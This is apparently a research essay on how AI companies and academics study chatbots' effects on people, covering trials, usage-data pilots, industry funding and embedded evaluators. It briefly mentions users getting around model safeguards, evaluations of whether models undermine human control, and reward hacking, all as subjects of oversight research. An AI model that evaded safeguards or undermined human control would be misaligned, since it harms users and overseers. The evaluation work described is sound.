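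Running a trial after a model's release only works if the company can undo a risky release. A company that runs the model on its own computers can add safeguards months later if the trial finds a problem, but it can't do that once people have downloaded the model. For downloadable models, the trial would have to come first, or the company would have to rely on evidence from a similar model.

Medicine already has standing trials of this kind, called platform trials, which test several treatments against a shared control group and add new treatments as they become available. Testing five chatbots in separate experiments, each with 2,450 people per group, takes 24,500 people, while testing them together with one control group takes 14,700. But if the chatbots arrive months apart, researchers need new control participants each time. People become more used to AI, so a new model might otherwise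 look better only because its users had more practice.

The METR essay says that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so giving participants another model adds little to the total. That is true if researchers only want to know whether access to AI helps. Active Site's participants could switch freely between models, so the trial couldn't show which one helped most. To rank the models, researchers would need a separate group for each.

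Companies could pool their money to pay for such a trial, and they have done so on a small scale. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, helped fund Active Site's trial. The Forum was consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over it. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. The board existed to check whether publishing could be dangerous, which is a good reason to have one in biology. If companies fund a study of whether chatbots harm their users, it would be safer not to give them seats on any such board.

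Academics can share costs too. From 2001, the NSF funded a programme called TESS that ran survey experiments free for researchers whose proposals passed peer review. A similar service for AI research could maintain the chat software, the participant panel and the agreements with model providers, so that doctoral students wouldn't have to set these up themselves.

### Can AI stand in for participants?

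Simulated participants would be the cheapest. Researchers can tell a language model to answer as a 45-year-old nurse from Leeds, then as thousands of other people, for a tiny fraction of £12 an hour.

There is some good evidence that language models can predict the results of some human experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The correlation was similarly high for unpublished experiments, which GPT-4 couldn't have seen in training. However, GPT-4 tended to exaggerate the size of the effects.

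Using AI to simulate people has worked less well when those people would be interacting with an AI, as with the simulated patients in the Oxford-led study of medical advice and the AI judges in Carro and colleagues' debates. These failures matter more for AI safety than GPT-4's success with surveys, because safety researchers often need to know whether people miss something that an AI would notice.

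A larger simulated sample doesn't fix this, because it reduces only random error. If the model is wrong about how nurses behave, an estimate from 100,000 simulated nurses will be precise but still wrong. Researchers can find out how wrong only by testing real nurses.

Simulated participants are more useful for preparing a study. A team with 50 versions of a warning label could use simulated participants to discard the confusing ones, then test the best three on people. That could save thousands of pounds, at the risk of discarding a label that real people would have understood. Simulation wouldn't have solved Active Site's problem, which was that nobody knew how many beginners would finish the tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest addressing that with larger pilot studies of real beginners.

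## How much does control of models and usage data favour the labs?

AI companies have a large advantage in studying what people do with chatbots, because they hold the conversations and can change the product. Their advantage is smaller in studying how chatbots affect people's lives, which the conversations rarely show. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside teams study Claude conversations, but only through summaries that Claude wrote. Academics have also collected millions of conversations from volunteers, who may not be typical users.

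### What only a company can do

A company that wants to know whether its chatbot gives bad advice about debt can search last month's conversations about debt, instead of paying volunteers to imagine that they owe money. It can check whether the same accounts come back later with a worse problem, and it can randomly give half its users a version that asks about their income first. It can also try the change on an unreleased model and keep that model the same until the experiment ends.

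Outsiders can do some of this without a company's help. The eight-week experiment on covert persuasion used a chatbot that the researchers had built themselves, so they could randomize its behaviour. An open model also stays the same for as long as researchers keep a copy. But a company can withdraw a commercial model in the middle of a project, as Jones and colleagues found with GPT-4.5.

Even the company cannot see what people do after they close the chat window. If someone asks for a letter to a creditor and rewrites it afterwards, the log contains only the first version.

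### The companies' own studies

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* (September 2025) presents what the company called the largest study so far of consumer use. Language models sorted more than a million conversations. About 49% of messages to ChatGPT asked for information or advice, 40% asked it to do a task and 11% were expressive, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. For some comparisons, the researchers could see results only for groups of at least 100 users. One of the researchers was David Deming, now dean of Harvard College. Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that the analysis left out minors, so it can't show how teenagers use ChatGPT.

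Companies can also link conversations to other records. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia, 2026) matched ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to workers' roles and to the finances of publicly traded employers. It found especially heavy use among early-career workers. An academic survey would need the cooperation of hundreds of employers to link the same records.

Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It used a model to classify what had happened in each transcript. People who knew more about the subject of their task succeeded more often, although the gap between intermediate and expert users was modest. Anthropic could check some of the labels against telemetry, the records that the software keeps automatically. The telemetry showed code changes in more than 90% of the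 sessions that the model had labelled as creating or changing code. Outsiders with only a transcript couldn't make that check. But telemetry can't show whether the new code contained a bug that nobody noticed.

One company's figures are hard to compare with another's. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) shows that Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each used a language model of its choice to sort conversations, and reported the results in categories of different breadth. If Claude users seem to do more technical work than ChatGPT users, some of the difference may come from how the conversations were sorted.

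OpenAI's own figures have also changed. In the 2025 study, the share of messages seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. In October 2026 the company published new figures, called Signals. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) points out that in Signals such messages make up about a fifth of the total and the rise is smaller. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports a fall in writing requests similar to the one in the earlier figures. The two sets cover different periods and may define the categories differently, but outsiders can't rerun either analysis to find out.

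The main complaint about company research is that "there is no independent source to corroborate it," as Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford, told Guo in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. Companies also choose what to leave out. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that recent company reports don't mention erotic conversations, although these could matter a lot to someone studying emotional dependence.

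### How Anthropic's pilot worked

In August 2026 Anthropic announced a pilot that partly answers this complaint. It used Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio, a tool that summarizes large numbers of conversations without showing them to anyone. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the steps:

1. In February Anthropic began working with three groups it already knew: a Stanford lab that studies language technology, an Oxford lab that studies how people process information, and METR.
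2. Each group wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation, such as whether the assistant disagreed with the user. Anthropic's staff helped with the wording.
3. The groups tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and could then revise them once more.
4. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final questions.
5. Claude answered the questions for about 250,000 conversations per group, all from April and May. Stanford and Oxford studied the ordinary chatbot, and METR studied Claude Code. The tool counted the answers to multiple-choice questions, sorted open-ended answers into clusters and dropped clusters with too few users.
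6. Anthropic's staff read every cluster description. They edited or removed those that explained how users had got around its safeguards, which affected between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations in each study.
7. The groups had about 60 days to analyse the results and share a draft.

Anthropic could object to a draft only on grounds of user privacy, potential misuse, confidential information or accuracy. Under the agreements, the groups could publish findings that were inconvenient for the company. Anthropic could have used the accuracy ground to dispute a conclusion, but it says it asked only for corrections to descriptions of the method. It also published the exact outputs the groups received, so other researchers can reanalyse the totals.

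The sample included only personal accounts, so it left out employees who use Claude through their company's account. This is a serious gap in a study of how people work with AI.

Anthropic also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London $1,000 in Claude credits and two weeks to try to attack the results.

The credits were for running the attacks, and Anthropic doesn't mention a fee. The researchers couldn't identify any users, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially. That will protect people better but also hide rare behaviour, such as the extreme emotional use that OpenAI found in a small number of its heaviest users. Each study also draws a new random sample, so outsiders can't follow the same people over time to see whether they become more dependent.

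### Questions that misfire

Claude answers questions about a conversation even when the conversation doesn't contain the answer. In Anthropic's example, a researcher asks about users' attitudes to running, and Claude might infer that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running because reading is a seated activity. Claude also tends to exaggerate problems in its descriptions, so it may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice".

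Anthropic's own researchers refine their questions by rewriting them many times over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't, because each new attempt would have needed another privacy review. They had to test their questions on WildChat instead, where people chat more casually and do more creative writing than on Claude. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that its wording had made the categories misleading.

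*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao et al., 2026) describes how the Stanford group checked its questions. For each question, the researchers labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with Claude's. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, so the researchers rewrote the questions until every label matched. But a perfect score on the ten conversations used for the rewriting doesn't show how well a question works on others. Even ten out of ten on fresh conversations would be consistent with a true accuracy of about 75%. The group then ran the questions on 10,000 more WildChat conversations, but checked only that the answers varied, not whether they were right.

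### What the outside teams found

The Stanford group studied 249,834 conversations. Claude classified 56% of the tasks in them as consequential or high-stakes, which broadly means that a mistake would affect other people, be hard to undo or cost a lot. But 34% of the conversations contained no task to classify, so only about 37% of all conversations involved a consequential or high-stakes task. Anthropic therefore overstated the result when it announced that over half of Claude conversations involved consequential tasks.

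In 72% of conversations, people led the work and Claude assisted. About half contained some friction, such as a vague request or a wrong answer, and people usually tried to fix the problem themselves.

The results for high-stakes tasks matter most for human oversight. People mainly reworked Claude's output in 60% of consequential conversations but only 52% of high-stakes ones. They mainly asked for explanations in 11% of consequential conversations and 21% of high-stakes ones. Shao and colleagues first interpret this shift as closer scrutiny, then warn in their conclusion that it might mean weaker oversight. Either could be true, since someone who asks Claude to explain a contract may be checking it or may be about to sign it. Reading a few dozen of the conversations might have settled the question, but nobody in the Stanford group could read them.

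Oxford and METR had only early results when Anthropic announced the pilot. The Oxford group found that people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, and pushed back more when it refused or disagreed. The group can't tell whether Claude's warmth made people more positive or positive people drew warmer replies. Anthropic has published accuracy tests of the tool only for conversation topics, not for users' emotions, which the Oxford group studies.

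METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time, though people may also give newer models different tasks. METR had good reason to want these data, because many developers in its own trial had refused to work without AI. Its method divides Claude's estimate of how long a task would take without AI by the time it takes with AI. Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) had used a similar measure on transcripts that METR could read, so it could check by hand that 100 messages labelled as human looked human.

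Anthropic said the pilot was slow by an AI lab's standards and took a lot of resources, and that the company hadn't yet decided how far to expand it. But only about six months passed between first contact and Stanford's results, which is quick for a university.

### Getting conversations from users

Researchers can also ask users for their conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built the *WildChat* dataset by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their conversations published anonymously. They collected a million conversations, and later versions of the dataset have over four million. Anyone can read the conversations and use them to check a classifier's mistakes.

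But WildChat's free chatbot was on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so its users were probably more technical than most. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that nearly 95% of them had only one conversation. Some of these may be returning users with new internet addresses, because WildChat identifies users by address, not account. Some of the traffic also doesn't look like conversation, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used only data from before September 2024 to avoid most of it.

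People can also donate conversations from the apps they normally use. *Bowling with ChatGPT* used histories that people had obtained from OpenAI under EU data protection law, which lets anyone request their own data. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) studied 50,001 turns from chats that 130 people had donated from the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. Donors gave 439 turns on average, but the median was 47, so a few heavy users supplied most of the material. Donors also choose what to hand over, as *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) acknowledges about a similar collection. Someone who is ashamed of depending on a chatbot may withhold the conversations that researchers need.

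The AI Observatory, which Reuel leads with Shayne Longpre, combines seven earlier collections into a dataset of 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 people and 52 models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its breadth is useful because users of different models may behave differently, and no company can publish its competitors' conversations. But combining seven groups of volunteers doesn't produce a representative sample.

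A single university has collected far more conversations than the Observatory. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* uses ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, shared by 73,852 people in the United States. It analyses 3.4 million of these conversations, about three times as many as OpenAI classified in its 2025 study. Health was the most common subject, at about one conversation in ten. The participants also chose to take part, but Rutgers can follow them for months, which the outside groups in Anthropic's pilot couldn't do.

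Researchers can use web traffic data without asking people for their conversations, but it reveals less than the conversations would. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* used traffic data from the company Similarweb to compare countries and age groups. This kind of data can show that chatbots are popular with students, but not whether the students are asking for explanations or finished essays.

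### Terms of service and European law

Academics who experiment with commercial models also have to follow the companies' rules. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. Several rules could affect ordinary research on people:

- Anthropic banned systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.
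- OpenAI banned classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits, which is a large part of what psychologists do.
- Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek had rules against impersonating humans. These could affect experiments in which participants don't know whether they are talking to a person or an AI.
- All five banned abuse of their platforms, which often included getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers have to do that to find out whether the safeguards work.

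Under these terms, an academic who used Claude to look for sadness in donated chats might be breaking the rules, while the Oxford group studied users' feelings with Anthropic's help. But Davidson and colleagues read the terms without interviewing researchers, so they can't say how many studies the rules have stopped. Researchers have still run large persuasion experiments on commercial models. The terms probably do more harm by making cautious universities nervous than by blocking research. Davidson and colleagues propose a standard clause that would allow genuine research with ethical oversight.

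In Europe, the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. Davidson and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that it was unclear whether the law covers language models. A chatbot that searches the web looks a lot like a search engine, but people also use it for private conversations, which need much stronger protection than public posts. If the law applies, researchers could ask for data without relying on the company's goodwill, but they would still need a way to check the data without exposing users.

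### Can research by permission be independent?

Meta's studies of the 2020 US election are the best-known test. Besides the experiment in which people deactivated their accounts, Meta and outside academics changed what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram. The academics had the final say over the papers and took no money from Meta, but Meta's staff handled the users' raw data. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, whom the project had invited as an observer, wrote in *Science* in 2023 that the research was rigorous but a poor model for future work. He called the arrangement "independence by permission". Meta had set the terms, and its staff knew far more than the academics about what data existed and what could be learned from them.

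In one experiment, some Facebook users got posts in chronological order for three months while others kept the usual feed, and the change had no detectable effect on political polarization. In 2024 other researchers pointed out in *Science* that Meta had made emergency changes to the usual feed around the election, partly to reduce misinformation, so for part of the experiment the comparison group wasn't seeing the normal feed. A chatbot update during an AI trial could cause the same problem, and outside researchers might not know to ask about it.

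Needing a lab's permission can also limit what readers see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers know that important evidence is missing, but they can't judge it for themselves.

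Anthropic's pilot was more open than that, and there is no sign that the company softened Stanford's conclusions. But Anthropic picked the groups, paid for the analysis and can turn down their next proposal, which gives researchers a reason to avoid upsetting it. None of the early findings was very damaging, so the promise to allow inconvenient ones hasn't been seriously tested. An outside panel, rather than Anthropic, could choose the projects.

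Volunteers could help outside teams find the questions that Claude gets wrong. If a few thousand Claude users let researchers read their conversations, the teams could run their questions on those conversations first and count Claude's mistakes. The volunteers would differ somewhat from other users, but they would be using Claude, unlike WildChat's users.

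## Does hiring social scientists into labs erode the university advantage?

Hiring social scientists into labs partly erodes the university advantage. AI companies now employ social scientists who trained and taught at leading universities. These researchers have better data than their former colleagues and work closer to the people who build the models. But their employer still decides what they can study and publish, and at least two researchers reportedly left OpenAI in 2025 over limits on publication. Many academics also have ties to technology companies, so working at a university doesn't guarantee independence.

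### Who works where

Technology companies hired social scientists long before ChatGPT. *Economists (and Economics) in Tech Companies* (Athey and Luca, 2018) reported that hundreds of PhD economists had joined these companies in the previous five years. They worked on business problems such as pricing and platform design, whereas AI labs now also hire people to study how their products affect society.

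Anthropic has the most visible group. In 2026 it combined three teams into the Anthropic Institute, led by co-founder Jack Clark. The Societal Impacts team studies how people use AI, the Economic Research team tracks its effects on jobs, and the Frontier Red Team looks for dangerous capabilities. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* put the total at around 30 people, though the red team's work is mostly technical. Anthropic's website lists 25 posts by Societal Impacts and 26 by Economic Research, compared with 51 by the alignment team.

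OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, is on leave from Duke University. According to OpenAI, his team includes three part-time "economists in residence": Annie Liang of Northwestern, Avinash Collis of Carnegie Mellon and Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton School. Three doctoral students are visiting researchers, and OpenAI supports 14 outside projects.

Google DeepMind employs many of the researchers whose work appears in earlier sections, including McKee. In January it advertised for a chief economist to study how economies might work after artificial general intelligence, as Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026) reports. Microsoft Research has employed sociologists, anthropologists and economists since well before ChatGPT. Public data on the size of these groups is hard to find.

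Several of the best-known recruits haven't fully left their universities. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Alexander Imas of Chicago joined Google, and that Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of Virginia joined Anthropic. All three are on leave. Others hold two posts, such as OpenAI's economists in residence and the researchers who work for both Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute.

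### Why the advantage may be fading

Money is one reason. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, estimate that the top 1% of AI scientists who publish from industry earn $1.5 million more a year than comparable academics. That gap has grown fivefold since 2001.

Lab researchers can also study things that outsiders rarely see. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) examined the company's own staff. By August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. This is valuable evidence about human oversight because it suggests that people can't simply read everything before approving it. An outside team would have needed Anthropic's permission to collect this evidence. But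 the researchers were studying their own employer, which sells these agents.

Researchers inside a company may find it easier to change the product. Anthropic hired Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social effects at OpenAI, to connect its economic research to model training. Anthropic (2026) states in its research agenda that the Institute will shape the company's decisions. Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, wants to find out whether the company can steer AI towards helping workers rather than replacing them, but said, "I don't actually know if it's possible or not," according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026).

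Those are plans, but a few changes are documented, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic made after asking the public how AI should behave. It is harder to find a public example of a lab changing a model because its own experiment showed the model was harming users. Labs may make such changes without announcing them, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that they don't.

Labs' better data doesn't answer every question. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time and left in May 2026, told Tiku that usage data can't show whether an outsourced worker is about to lose their job to an AI agent. A university economist might learn more about that from employment records than a lab economist could from usage data.

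### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher at OpenAI, left in September 2025. That December, WIRED reported on a farewell message in which Cunningham described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team had left. Anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on economic harms such as job losses, and that it preferred positive findings, such as a report that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarises WIRED's report.

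OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told staff in an internal message that OpenAI shouldn't avoid hard subjects. But he added that because the company put AI into the world, people expected it to take responsibility for the outcomes as well as study them.

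Both accounts could be true, since a team can grow while its employer becomes pickier about what it publishes. The allegation is hard to check because neither eWeek nor Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* identifies a paper that OpenAI blocked. Gizmodo reports that Chatterji answers to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs. This is a poor arrangement for unwelcome research even if Lehane never interferes, because an economist may hesitate to give an unflattering result to the person who has to defend the company in public.

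Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, complained before Cunningham did. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI then disbanded his team, which worked on preparing for very advanced AI, and moved its staff elsewhere.

The problem may extend beyond OpenAI. Brad Carson, a former university president, told Tiku that academics who had moved to technology companies had sent him policy papers that their new employers wouldn't let them publish. Carson didn't name the companies, and he isn't a neutral observer, because he now chairs a political fundraising group that Anthropic supports. In a more systematic study, Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more, although researchers who want to publish less may be more likely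 to move.

A tenured professor with a similar finding can publish it without asking an employer. That freedom is the part of the university advantage that labs can't gain by hiring academics. A professor on leave at a lab can more easily resign over a blocked paper because they have a job to go back to, but resigning doesn't give them the right to publish the company's data.

### What each side publishes

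If companies avoid awkward topics, it should show in their publications. Strauss and his co-authors at the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), a US nonprofit, tested this with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). The researchers used an AI model to identify 1,178 safety and reliability papers by title and abstract and sort them into eight categories. The companies' safety research was mostly about aligning and testing models before release.

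Strauss and colleagues then searched for words linked to high-risk uses. The figures of 4% for companies and 6% for universities come from this search, and they are shares of all the generative AI papers, not just the safety papers. The results vary a lot by topic, as this table of some of their counts shows. The percentages are out of 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers, which are the totals after dividing credit among authors' employers.

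| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical use | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |

Universities focused more on medicine and misinformation, while companies focused more on accuracy, which their customers also care about. Both devoted nearly the same small share of their research to persuasion, flattery and addiction, which are central to human-subject safety research. Universities were free to study these topics but rarely did. Even these small shares are probably too high, because the search terms for these topics included "reward-hacking", which usually means an AI gaming its own training.

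The search also missed relevant work. A paper about people accepting wrong answers would count only if its title or abstract contained one of the search terms. The sample left out system cards, where OpenAI published its voice persuasion experiments, and every university outside the United States, including Oxford. Strauss and colleagues found nothing on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although OpenAI and MIT published their studies of emotional dependence in March 2025, the last month covered. Much of the research in earlier sections and most of the hiring came later. The analysis is decent evidence that both labs and universities neglected these topics until early 2025, but it can't show whether the new lab teams have changed that.

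Companies may also influence what academics study, because doctoral students choosing a topic will notice the most cited papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety research than any of the six universities.

### How sponsorship changes results

Medicine has the best evidence on whether funding affects findings. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* describes a Cochrane review of 48 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by sponsor. Industry-sponsored studies were more likely to report that a treatment worked and less likely to find harms.

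The amount of industry involvement may matter too. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. Some of this gap may exist because companies pay the whole cost of trials they expect to succeed.

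Not every review finds this pattern. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* reviewed 67 trials of additives in infant formula and found no significant link between funding and conclusions. But 80% of the industry-funded trials were positive, compared with 64% of the independently funded ones. With only 11 independently funded trials, the review was too small to rule out a large effect.

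Sponsorship can change what a field believes without anyone faking results. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe and effective. Those scientists could be honest, but the money helped them publish more and rise in the profession, so their methods spread. The essay also cites evidence that scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to link passive smoking to lung cancer.

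Companies can also fund good research into causes of a problem other than their product. The essay's examples include Coca-Cola paying for research on exercise and obesity. An AI company could similarly fund studies of which lonely people become dependent on chatbots, rather than which chatbot designs make people dependent. Both are worth studying, but only research on design is likely to lead to rules about the product.

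Researchers' statistical choices can matter as well. In the Meta collaboration on the 2020 election, people who left the platform were less likely to vote for Trump. The p-value, which measures how easily chance alone could produce such a result, was 0.015 before the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes and 0.076 afterwards, so they reported no significant effect. But Meta's own paper on the benefits of Facebook for well-being had accepted any p-value below 0.1. The stricter test was good practice, but the looser standard for a finding that favored Meta is worrying.

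### Universities have conflicts too

Academics often have ties to the companies they study and often don't mention those ties. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Only 20% of the papers revealed such a tie.

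The ties were concentrated among a few prominent people. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had ties, but almost all those with six or more of these papers did. Of the academics who edited the papers for the journals, 34% had ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also estimated how many anonymous reviewers had ties, and concluded that only about one paper in five had no industry ties among its authors, editors or reviewers. That figure relies on a small group of reviewers who agreed to be named, so it is much less certain than the 49%.

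Papers with industry ties were more common in research on why users share misinformation than in research on how platforms work. This could be because companies preferred to fund studies of users, or because the researchers they supported were already interested in users. A tie also doesn't show that a paper is biased, since the definition is broad enough to include a Twitter study by someone with an old Google grant. The researchers themselves disclosed that two of them belong to a centre that has received money and computing credits from Microsoft, which shows how hard such ties are to avoid.

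AI research is developing similar ties. Germán Reyes, who co-wrote the Middlebury trial of ChatGPT, is among the researchers OpenAI now supports. Readers of his next paper should know about that support, though it doesn't make the trial's favourable result for ChatGPT suspect. Academics also accept free credits and early access to models, and may worry about losing them.

Researchers who take no company money may still want a company job. Stephen Casper, now a professor at Harvard, told Tiku that most people on the floor of his former MIT office had "some potential idea" of working for Anthropic one day. A student with that hope may avoid a study that would embarrass Anthropic, and no disclosure form covers future employers. Academics are also tempted to look for striking results, another conflict they don't have to declare.

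### Could outside researchers work inside the labs?

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. These may not be narrow in practice, given how much Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment of AI-driven research.

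OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months testing whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests.

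OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but safety researchers told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the pilot fell far short of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but agreed that OpenAI hadn't kept the promise. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by early December Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Apollo might not be able to tell whether the models could act against users. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under. Any social scientist who negotiates access should ask for the same right, because it helps readers judge whether a reassuring result came from an inspection that could have found a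 problem.

None of the four groups is a university, and their announced work is about models, not users. But similar access would be very useful for social science. A sociologist inside a lab could see which A/B tests the company ran on its users, which pilots it stopped early and whether anyone acted on the results. Someone with that access at Meta in 2020 could have reported that Project Mercury existed.

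The arrangement would need some changes. Six weeks or even four months is short for fieldwork, compared with ten months for the study of radiologists. Employees might fear for their jobs if they spoke openly, so an outside ethics board should approve the study and the researcher should control the interview notes. Users haven't agreed to let a visiting academic read their conversations, so the researcher would still have to use summaries, as in Anthropic's data pilot, or recruit volunteers.

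A more modest reform would be for journals to stop exempting companies from ethics review. Bak-Coleman and colleagues' 2025 essay proposes that journals require independent approval for every study a technology company runs on people, perhaps with public registration. This would help show how many approved studies are never published. But a company could still skip the process for experiments it didn't plan to publish, and only someone inside the company could count those.
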